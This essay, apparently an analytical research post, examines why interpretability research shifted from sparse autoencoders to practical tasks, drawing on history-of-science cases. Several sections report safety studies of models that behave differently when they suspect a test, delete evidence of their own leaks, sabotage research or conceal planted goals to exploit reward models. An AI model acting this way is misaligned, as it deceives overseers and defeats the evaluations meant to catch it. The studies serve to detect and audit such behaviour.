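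One commenter objected to the goal itself, arguing that no person could fully understand a model because it absorbs so much of the world's detail. Answering even one question with certainty wouldn't be much easier, because someone would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. Approximate answers are more realistic, but even those are hard to trust because networks often compensate when researchers disable a part. The commenter also asked why the project should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if approximate answers are enough. But the commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, so much of this dispute is about the goal rather than near-term experiments.

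Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods may only work up to a point. If developers use a probe's results to correct a model, they may train the model to evade the probe. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead. This argument is a reason to want complete understanding, but it isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it.

### What disappointment explains

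The DeepMind team was already using a downstream task when it decided that SAEs had failed, so disappointment doesn't simply explain its turn to such tasks. Smith and colleagues set up the harmful-intent test because they had no list of a model's true features to compare latents with, and so couldn't tell how well SAEs worked. Farrell and colleagues had tested unlearning months earlier. These researchers tried downstream tasks because they were uncertain about SAEs, and were disappointed only after seeing the results.

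Disappointment does explain the March 2025 decision fairly well. The team announced it along with the failed prediction and gave the failures as its reasons. But the decision was mainly about a tool, and the team was hardly giving up exploration. Its next planned projects included comparing models before and after further training and studying models that reason at length before they answer, both new subjects with few settled concepts.

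By December the disappointment had spread to the larger goal of reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites slow progress toward that goal, by the team and by others, and reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing. Even after all the work on SAEs, it reports, a steering vector from a single pair of prompts was the best way to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the post also gives reasons that have little to do with past failures. Newer models behave in more interesting ways, which makes for better proxy tasks, and most existing techniques work poorly on models that act in complex environments over many steps. The team says the best argument for its new approach is that it seems to have more impact.

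The team continued to support exploration after this second change too. The post recommends curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit their time and look for an objective check at the end. Team members disagreed about how much undirected science the field needs, but agreed that some researchers should do it.

These are one team's reasons, partly written in hindsight, and they may not hold for the rest of the field. Gao had also spent 2024 on SAEs, and he responded by switching tools but keeping the same goal. Disappointment with SAEs was therefore not enough to make a researcher pragmatic. Gao and the DeepMind team differed in how likely they thought another tool was to succeed, and in how much they expected to achieve without one.

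## Had the methods matured enough to be applied?

Researchers may also turn to practical tasks because their tools have become good enough to use. Applied to interpretability, this argument has three premises:

- Exploration gave the field reliable tools.
- Reliable tools can solve problems that matter to people outside the field.
- A maturing science turns to such problems once it can solve them.

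If all of this is true, the turn to downstream tasks was a sign of success. But the turn alone is poor evidence that the methods had matured, because people in immature fields work on practical problems too. Physicians, for example, treated infections for centuries before anyone knew what caused them. The argument therefore depends on how well the tools work.

### Engines before thermodynamics

A tool can mature long before anyone has a theory of how it works. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712. Around 1770, John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, changed one part at a time, and used the results to design engines that needed far less coal. James Watt's separate condenser saved even more coal. Carnot didn't publish his limit on the efficiency of heat engines until 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

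Smeaton varied conditions as an exploratory researcher would, but he wanted better engines, not new concepts. He had no way to know how much improvement was still possible. In its modern form, Carnot's limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T₂/T₁

where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), an engine can turn at most 16% of the heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed around 1%. The formula also shows that hotter steam raises the limit.

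This history supports using interpretability tools before anyone can explain them. But without a theory, it is much harder to know whether such a tool has worked than it was for a mine owner to see whether the water level was falling. A researcher who steers a model to stop it from recognising tests can't directly see whether it still recognises them.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the best-known success, Anthropic's researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the method. The main test had 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Without the subtraction, it misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80% it wrote that the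 situation looked like a test.

The researchers prepared 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE latents, including four that had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The other four each came from a pair of prompts. One, for example, was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

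Steering with each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some directions also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. In one scenario, the model learned that a scan was about to reveal its leak of company techniques to students. It refused to delete the files without steering but deleted them when steered. Its unsteered answer hadn't mentioned a test, so the model may have been influenced by a suspicion that it didn't write down.

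The 8% figure was the highest of 14 results, each from only 100 scenarios. If we treat these as a random sample of similar scenarios, 8 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering. The effect of steering also varied between tests. It raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent on a test of research sabotage, but had no effect on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the newer model's good behaviour, and that training had also made it better behaved.

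One rival explanation is that the vector contained more than evaluation awareness. Suppose it was the sum of a direction e for awareness and a direction g for ethical behaviour. Subtracting it at strength α would then give

x − α(e + g) = x − αe − αg

The model might misbehave because it had lost some of g, even if it would never behave worse outside a test. Subtracting ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones caused no misaligned actions. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a mixed vector, because a random latent would probably not contain g. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility themselves but thought it unlikely, partly because their pairs of prompts didn't refer to good or bad behaviour. The DeepMind team also doubts it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

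Results from a later model give some support to those doubts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes similar steering on Claude Opus 4.5, which made the model mention tests less often but barely increased its misbehaviour. If the vectors generally removed ethical behaviour along with awareness, misalignment should have risen there too. Hua, who was studying evaluation awareness outside Anthropic, guesses that changes in training had made Opus rely less on recognising a test as a reminder to behave well. A commenter suggested that steering might only make a model less willing to mention a test it still recognises, in which case researchers would wrongly think they had removed the awareness.

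### Why one pair of prompts was enough

The DeepMind team was struck that the best vector in the Sonnet audit came from a single pair of prompts. In 2024, the team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against a concept as abstract as evaluation awareness.

A likely explanation is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The prompts about real and fictional scenarios are almost identical, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share, such as grammar and topic. The remainder may include some unrelated content, but it should also include much of what the network uses to distinguish fiction from reality. An SAE may spread the same content over several latents. The latents in the audit had labels such as "Fantasy / fiction", "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". Subtracting one of them may remove only part of the concept.

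The comparison didn't control for vector length, though. The researchers scaled all the SAE directions to the same length but multiplied the prompt-pair vectors by a constant, which left their lengths unequal. Some vectors may have had larger effects simply because they were longer. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the SAE latent "Fake or suspicious content" and the fictional-scenario vector both increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The evidence shows that a method that takes very little compute did about as well as SAEs, but it doesn't show which method is better in general.

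SAEs were also better suited than the pairs of prompts to finding a concept the researchers hadn't named beforehand. By comparing versions of the model from different stages of training, the researchers found which latents had become more active on the tests. In this case, however, they would have noticed anyway from the model's own remarks.

### Finding a planted goal

Discovery matters more when a model's outputs don't show what is wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit most of these flaws and conceal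 why.

Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal. The result shows that access helped, but not how much interpretability contributed.

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent working alone won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may win less often on other models.

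The game is also a weak proxy for a real audit because the training data contained documents that described the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one trained on data that lacked them. The SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for suspicious text. If a model developed a bad goal by itself, there might be no such documents to find.

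A much larger test was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and up to ten guesses about each model. The investigator found the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools. Those tools had another model write many varied prompts and collected the replies, without using activations.

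Tools that did use activations helped mainly with the easier models, but sometimes a great deal. The best of them was the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on one group of models that opposed AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal the right clue without helping, because the investigator might stop using it too soon or follow a false lead. A tool's usefulness therefore also depends on how well the investigator can judge when to believe it.

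Some audits don't need interpretability. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations for the audit, and the auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The system's summary had flagged only one saboteur. However, these models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and access to activations should help most with hidden problems.

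### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make discovery easier with the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. One copy of the language model receives an activation h and writes a description. A second copy reads the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success by

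FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 when the guess is always the average activation, h̄, and 1 when reconstruction is perfect. The evaluated NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a description is true or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs learned to write garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers largely avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. But the descriptions still often contain false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the input. The researchers trust general themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

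One of the most convincing uses was in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Anyone with the data could confirm that these examples existed, whether or not the NLA had described the model's processing correctly.

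The researchers also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model didn't mention. They described activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description suggested awareness of a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. With 50 descriptions per response, an error in one description in 1,000 would cause about 5% of responses to be counted by accident, if the errors were independent. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that.

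Results with NLAs also partly addressed the concern that success in the auditing game depended on finding suspicious documents. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The improvement is encouraging, though the agents still failed most of the time. The NLA also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have retained some knowledge of the invented study. In addition, the researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

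By 2026, Anthropic was using several of these methods together on its leading models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE latents for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the alignment assessment, reports that steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions by about 4%, while steering towards negative ones reduced them by 5% to 6%. This runs against the assumption that a happier model is safer. *Claude Fable 5*, a reposted announcement, shows that Anthropic also used interpretability in its assessment of Mythos 5. Such frequent use shows that auditors find the methods useful, but it doesn't establish how often the methods mislead them.

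### Does solving a problem validate an insight?

Sam Marks defends practical tests as a way to check interpretability research, whose results can be illusory, or true but unimportant. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, which is supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led a network to its answer. Saliency maps for a network with random weights looked as convincing as those for a trained one. Researchers can check for such errors, but they often think of the right check only after a method has fooled them. Marks argues that an insight is less likely to be illusory or unimportant if it lets people solve a problem that nobody else can.

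Marks accepts artificial problems, but he wants researchers to compare their method with the best alternative that works under the same conditions. One of his own projects shows how difficult that is. He and his colleagues wanted to predict people's professions from short biographies, but in their labelled examples, gender and profession always went together. They removed the parts of a model that seemed to represent gender, and this worked better than the only suitable baseline they knew. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well.

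The Sonnet audit does better by this standard. The DeepMind team points out that more realistic tests, the obvious alternative to steering, are hard to make, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. The team couldn't think of another method that it expected to beat steering. But the audit mainly shows that subtracting the vector changes behaviour. Whether the vector represents evaluation awareness needs separate evidence, because a mixed vector could have produced the same 8%.

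Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge the whole field partly by its practical use. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to do something outside interpretability that they otherwise wouldn't have done. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 is among their examples of work that does well on both.

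It is less clear what people did differently because of the steering. Hua notes that Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, wasn't trained on prompts resembling the misalignment tests. The audit may have prompted this change, but Sonnet's frequent remarks about being tested were reason enough for it.

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability has yet to fully mature because it lacks agreed standards, and they propose actionability as part of the remedy. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also accept interpretability researcher David Bau's argument that nobody can know in advance which curiosity-driven work will prove useful.

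The commenter who welcomed the DeepMind team's turn as a sign of a paradigm relied on Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. But Kuhn was describing competition between ways of doing the science. A steering vector competes with prompts and better test data, and outperforming them doesn't establish a shared theory of networks. Kuhn also thought that scientists in mature fields make fast progress partly because, unlike engineers, they don't have to choose problems by how urgently society wants them solved. A turn to urgent safety problems isn't a mistake on that account, but it looks more like engineering.

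### When the score replaces the question

Critics of pragmatic interpretability object that if researchers keep whatever beats a baseline, they may stop asking whether they have learned anything about networks. NLAs are a good example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a statement to a particular part of an activation, and that the model writing the description might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An NLA could therefore help an auditor win more games by guessing well, without helping anyone better understand how the network works.

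Under this pressure, a team might choose tools only by their overall success rate on AuditBench. It would then choose the ones that write varied prompts and probably stop developing activation oracles, which helped so much with the models that opposed regulation. Averages favour tools that work on common, easy problems, but safety researchers may most need a tool for a rare problem that conversation doesn't reveal.

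Researchers can reduce this risk by scoring understanding as well. Orgad and colleagues recommend checking whether a change to one component has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test of this kind, which checks whether an NLA's description captured something the model used. They took a poem that Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit", edited the description to refer to a mouse, and steered the model with a steering vector made from the difference between the original and edited descriptions. The steering had modest success, working about half the time and most often producing "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme.

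The objection is therefore strongest against projects judged only by their final outcomes, and weaker against those that use a practical problem to choose what to study and then test the explanation separately. The DeepMind team accepts much the same distinction and describes the Sonnet audit as an application of model internals rather than an advance in understanding.

### What produced the successes

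The Sonnet result came mainly from exploration and engineering. Researchers had found by experiment that subtracting activations could isolate useful directions, as others had earlier found with word vectors. Anthropic had no theory to predict which of the 14 vectors would work best or how strongly to apply it. Its researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error, looking for a clear effect that didn't make the model incoherent. They said they didn't yet understand the mechanism behind the effect.

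Theory played a larger role in SAEs, which were motivated by the superposition hypothesis. Their latents then helped auditors explore models. NLAs depend more on engineering. They became practical because researchers could train two large language models together, and they work partly because such models can already describe some of their own activations. None of these successes required a theory that could predict when the tool would fail.

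The claim that exploration produced reliable tools is therefore only partly true. Steering can reliably change some behaviours, and auditors can use SAEs and NLAs to find explanations worth checking. But auditors can't yet rely on any of these methods to rule out a problem, and they often need another method to confirm one they find. The methods are mature enough for careful use in an audit, much as Newcomen's engine was good enough for a mine, but they aren't a settled science.

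The successes also came too late to have started the turn, though they may have persuaded more people to do practical work. The DeepMind team cut back its SAE research in March 2025, about six months before the Sonnet audit and more than a year before the NLA paper. The steering and probing methods that were ready in 2024 were mostly simple. SAEs had absorbed much of the field's effort, but researchers were still looking for a task on which they clearly outperformed other methods.

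## Did outside pressure cause the turn?

If the tools of 2024 weren't ready and disappointment explains only part of the change, pressure from outside the field may explain the rest. Interpretability researchers work for companies that release AI models, depend on grants, or want governments to act on their findings. By 2025, some employers, funders and officials were openly asking what interpretability could do for safety.

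### What counts as pressure

People put pressure on researchers when they control something the researchers need and make a demand that changes what the researchers do. If a company asks for work its researchers had already chosen, the request didn't cause their choice. Employers control salaries, computing power and access to models. Funders choose between proposals, and governments can pay for research or write rules that companies have to follow. Critics control very little, but if they give a field a reputation for useless work, it may find it harder to recruit.

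Many interpretability researchers also believe that dangerous AI may come within a few years. This belief makes them hurry, much as an employer's deadline would, but it is their own rather than a constraint imposed on them. They would presumably still hold it if their employer lost interest in safety.

Outside pressure can influence researchers without anyone ordering them to study something. For *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, Kurath and Maasen (2006) interviewed fifteen scientists who studied the health effects of very small particles. They treat outside problems as requirements that a discipline perceives and accepts in its own way, not as direct intervention by society. One toxicologist at a German research centre told them that politics and industry needed the field's research, and that the field therefore needed their support. An interpretability team could likewise choose all its own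 projects while knowing which results its company would use.

### When can outsiders usefully steer a science?

In the 1970s, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn proposed that outside goals can properly direct a science once its basic theory is mature. They called this *finalization*, from the Latin *finis*, an end or goal. *Finalization in science* (Krohn, Schäfer and colleagues, 1983) divides a discipline's development into explorative, paradigmatic and post-paradigmatic phases.

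In the explorative phase, researchers have no theory strong enough to determine which problems matter or what order to tackle them in. Practical problems can attract scientists and money, but largely by accident. In the paradigmatic phase, researchers are completing a theory, and outside goals mostly distract them. By the post-paradigmatic phase, they have a general theory that applies to far more problems than they could ever study. The theory gives them no reason to prefer one problem to another, so society can choose among them without holding up the science.

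Nordmann (2008), in *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, traces much of the idea of a finished theory to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Heisenberg called a theory "closed" if it had reached its final form and held wherever its concepts applied. His four examples included Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electrodynamics. When a closed theory seems to fail, physicists blame the set-up or an auxiliary assumption. Heisenberg left open how much of the world such a theory covers, and people still have to find that out case by case.

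Fluid mechanics, one of the finalization group's case studies, shows what a mature theory can do for a practical problem. Physicists had the basic equations for ordinary fluids by 1845 but couldn't solve them for most shapes. In 1904, Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to a surface. For smooth flow along a flat plate, the thickness of this layer is about

δ = 5√(νx/U)

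where x is the distance from the front edge, U is the speed of the flow and ν measures how viscous the fluid is for its density. In air moving at 50 metres per second, the layer is about 0.9 millimetres thick ten centimetres behind the edge. Engineers who wanted to calculate the drag on a wing could ignore friction outside the layer, and they could use the full equations to work out when this shortcut would fail. Nobody can do the same for a steering vector.

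If the finalization thesis is right, the turn of 2025 was an accidental meeting between a young field and a practical problem. It doesn't count as finalization, because interpretability had no finished theory to apply. We should expect researchers in such a field to find useful fixes by trial and error, without knowing much about where those fixes will fail. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits that description well.

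The phases are too coarse to help anyone decide when to move from exploration to theory, though. Standard examples of the explorative phase include all of electrodynamics before Maxwell, which puts Ørsted's first compass experiment in the same phase as Ampère's final force law.

The thesis also set off a bitter debate in Germany between 1976 and 1982. Critics objected that it would subordinate the search for truth to social relevance, and possibly to the dominant political interests. Schäfer (1983), in *The Finalization Debate*, replied that some of these critics had presented insults as objective argument. Some philosophers raised a more damaging objection, that the group had never shown any theory to be complete in an interesting sense. If no theory is ever complete, anyone who follows the advice to wait for a complete one will wait forever.

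The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that research need not move away from use as it moves towards understanding. He asked separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) gives an example of three combinations of answers, with Niels Bohr for pure basic research, Thomas Edison for pure applied research, and Louis Pasteur for basic research inspired by use. Pasteur began studying fermentation in the 1850s partly because a distiller's beetroot alcohol kept going sour. He had no mature theory of microbes to apply, and his work helped lay the foundations of microbiology.

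The development of the transistor is a more recent case. According to an essay also titled *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the researchers moved between basic and applied work so quickly that neither label alone described what they did. The essay adds that the distinction is sharpest when people seek funding for future work. Funders may therefore push researchers to choose a label that would matter much less in the laboratory.

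In Stokes's view, a team can take its problem from safety and still learn something general about networks. The DeepMind team did this to a modest extent with its test on harmful requests, where it also learned something about reconstruction error. Its study of shutdown resistance solved its problem without teaching the team anything general about networks, so it is closer to the purely applied research Stokes associated with Edison.

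Nordmann describes another outcome in research on molecular-scale materials. Researchers there often stretch theories made for larger or smaller objects to fit, and don't try to build their own. One group got a current to pass through a molecular device. When peer reviewers asked for an explanation, the group gave a plausible mechanism, though it could easily have given a different one. Interpretability could develop the same way if people outside the field pay for control over models and nobody asks why the control works.

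### Who was asking for results?

The clearest demand came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In April 2025, his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* announced the company's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems work. Yet he also bet that interpretability would take another five to ten years to become a dependable way of diagnosing advanced models, which is at least three years later than the company's goal. At the end of 2026, auditors still can't use interpretability tools to rule out a problem.

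Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned competitors that Anthropic would try to use it for commercial advantage. His example was lending, where the law can require a company to explain why it refused someone a mortgage. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. But he opposed making such tests compulsory, because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

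Amodei was pressing for results, but hardly for researchers to settle for partial understanding. He wanted something like a brain scan that would find lying, power-seeking and many other problems in one examination. He pointed out that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. An employee who took his essay as an instruction might well have concluded that the company needed bigger dictionaries of features.

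The US government made a similar request. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan also called for federal research to prioritise fundamental advances in interpretability, but it did not require anything of the companies' interpretability teams.

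Private funders didn't clearly favour practical work either. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas included activation monitoring and applications of interpretability, but also toy models and better ways to find features, so researchers who wanted to keep exploring could have applied.

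Critics made the most direct calls for researchers to change their methods. In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT began a series of essays, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, arguing that researchers should judge their tools by whether engineers can do something useful with them. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a writer who is evidently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety because he doubted the approach. He thought the DeepMind team's disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. He also blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, who founded much of the field and leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

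The dates make it hard to attribute the turn simply to outside pressure. Casper's essays appeared eight months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the field responded to that paper by putting even more work into SAEs, so criticism alone was evidently not enough to redirect it. The demands from Amodei and the White House came after March 2025, by which time the DeepMind team had already cut back its SAE research. Those demands could have influenced the team's larger change of goal that December, but not the earlier tests on downstream tasks.

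Hendrycks's complaint also raises the possibility that social pressure had held back the turn. If admiration for a few leading researchers kept people working on dictionaries, the turn may have come partly because that pressure weakened. The DeepMind team similarly suspects that the field will do more curiosity-driven science than is worthwhile, because many researchers find this work the most appealing.

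### DeepMind's denial

The DeepMind team anticipated the question of whether it was only trying to prove itself useful to Google, and answered no. It said it has a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact as it thinks best. It also said that people outside the companies building the most advanced AI had argued for much the same approach, and named Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley.

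In 2022, researchers at Redwood, Shlegeris's organisation, published a circuit explaining how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John. Redwood later moved most of its effort to methods for safely using models that nobody can trust. It had no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't explain that move. This example shows that people can reach this conclusion without working for Google, but it doesn't show how the DeepMind team reached it.

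The tasks the team recommends are better evidence. The team distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, in which researchers treat a present-day use, such as monitoring for misuse, as the goal itself. It instead recommends proxy tasks for problems with future systems, such as finding a planted goal. A manager who mainly wanted returns for Google would more likely have asked for monitoring. But the team's best-known test was on detecting harmful requests, which a company with a public chatbot can use immediately.

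The team explains its urgency by saying that it wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and that it gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, arrives in two to five years. These timelines could change a researcher's choice of project without any demand from an employer. Suppose a short project would certainly do 6 units of good, while a long project would do 10, but only if researchers finish it before AGI arrives. The long project is the better choice only if its chance of finishing in time is above 60%.

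However, the team says that tighter feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and researchers progress faster when they can check each one. Someone who expects AGI late could therefore still accept most of the team's advice without sharing all of its urgency.

Short timelines don't lead everyone to pragmatic work, either. Amodei was at least as worried about time as the DeepMind team was, but he thought recent work on circuits had brought the field to the verge of a breakthrough. The team knew about the same work and thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. They disagreed about how much progress to expect, and past disappointments had affected the team's expectations.

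A denial about Google doesn't cover every influence. The team thanks Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, for many long discussions and for being right about many of these points well before the team was. This sounds like persuasion, but a senior colleague's arguments may carry extra weight even without an order.

The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin was worried about a different audience, politicians and company leaders. The commenter thought much of AI safety research had drifted towards producing evidence to persuade them instead of trying to solve the underlying problem, and that pragmatic interpretability was a step in the same direction, though more principled than most of that work. A project to stop models from behaving differently when tested could help developers fix a model, or it could become material for convincing officials that there is a problem.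 If the commenter is right, officials can influence research without asking for anything, because researchers have them in mind when choosing projects.

### Was the turn strongest where the pressure was?

If outside pressure was the main cause, the organisations under the most pressure should have turned furthest. Any comparison between organisations has to be rough, because nobody has measured the pressure and researchers within the same organisation often disagree.

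| Organisation | Main outside demands | Interpretability work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Safety reports on new models | Cut back research on SAE design, adopted proxy tasks, released Gemma Scope 2 for others |
| Anthropic | The 2027 goal and audits before releases | Used several methods in audits, often through open-ended exploration, and studied neurons |
| OpenAI | A very large consumer business and safety reports | Included weight-sparse transformers, part of an attempt at complete explanations |
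| Goodfire | Investors who expect a return | Included basic studies of what neurons represent |
| Academic groups | Grants and publications | Built practical tests such as AxBench, while others defended curiosity |

Lindsey's team at Anthropic mostly explored, even though Anthropic should be the best case for the pressure explanation. Its chief executive had set a public goal for its interpretability researchers, and the company wanted their findings before it released a model. The team's work on evaluation awareness began with curiosity about what would happen if the researchers steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, they spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant" (the character a chatbot plays) is. They eventually found a direction that seemed to represent it, and only then came up with tasks such as making the model harder to jailbreak.

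Anthropic moved towards nearer-term safety work in 2026, as Lindsey reported, which fits the pressure explanation better. But Anthropic also produced Shone and Dunlap's basic study of neurons that year. Goodfire published similar work even though it has investors, and Gao defended the goal of complete understanding despite commercial pressure at OpenAI.

The work of academic groups also counts against this explanation. *AxBench*, by Stanford researchers who had no model to release, tested SAEs against practical baselines before the DeepMind team announced its decision. Another researcher commented that, almost a year before the DeepMind post, they had written about moving away from mechanistic interpretability because the ambitious version didn't seem to be working. But academics have their own pressures. A benchmark with a clear winner may be easier to publish than a long search for concepts,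 which could lead university researchers to turn to tasks without any concern for safety.

Even if practical work perfectly tracked outside pressure, it would be hard to tell whether the pressure caused it, because companies that release leading models need audits and their researchers also get to study those models first. The DeepMind team thinks this early access partly explains the success of Lindsey's team, since a model that nobody has examined offers plenty of interesting things to find. DeepMind's own researchers read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for strange behaviour and for signs that the model suspected a test. They found some of both, including a remark from the model that its trust in reality was fading, and the model's safety report briefly discussed the work. They may have studied the transcripts because the company needed a safety report, because the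 transcripts were fascinating, or both.

The comparison therefore suggests that outside pressure alone did not cause the turn, though it may have contributed. Audits probably influenced which problems researchers chose and how soon they needed an answer. It is less obvious that audits affected whether researchers tried to understand what they found.

### What would settle the matter

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the researchers' own accounts, which are good evidence of the reasons they were aware of and willing to publish. The DeepMind team's account is more credible because it includes unflattering admissions, such as significant tactical errors in its SAE research. But the team's denial about Google is weak evidence by itself, because a team that felt pressure from its employer would probably not have said so in public. Researchers also can't easily know what they would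 have chosen in a different job, and people who disliked practical work may have left or never applied.

Private records from before the decisions would be more informative. Project proposals from 2024 would show whether the DeepMind team chose downstream tasks to find out if SAEs worked, as it says, or because managers had asked for something useful. Requests for computing power would show which projects the company turned down. Promotion criteria would show whether the company rewarded work on a model's safety report more than new findings about networks. For academics, rejected grant applications and reviewers' scores would be useful.

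Researchers could also look for a case where demand changed but the scientific evidence didn't. For example, a funder might stop paying for practical applications of interpretability but continue to pay for basic work. If its grantees went back to studying features within a year, they had probably chosen the practical tasks because of the funding. Grantees who looked for another funder so they could continue those tasks probably believed in them.

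## Rules for deciding when to stop exploring

Researchers have to decide whether to continue a project long before anyone can establish why their field changed direction. Stable concepts, quantitative laws and successful predictions help little with that decision, because they tend to appear after exploration has succeeded. Someone who has spent two weeks on a puzzling result usually has none of them yet, and has to judge whether to spend the next two weeks on it or on something else.

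### DeepMind's two-week limit

The most explicit rule in the field comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It applies to projects that begin with curiosity, since projects that begin with a proxy task already have a score to check. Researchers who follow it:

1. Start in a setting that seems likely to matter for several separate reasons.
2. Decide in advance how long to explore freely. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks.
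3. When the time is up, look for a proxy task, or a prediction stated without interpretability terms, that would check what they think they have found.
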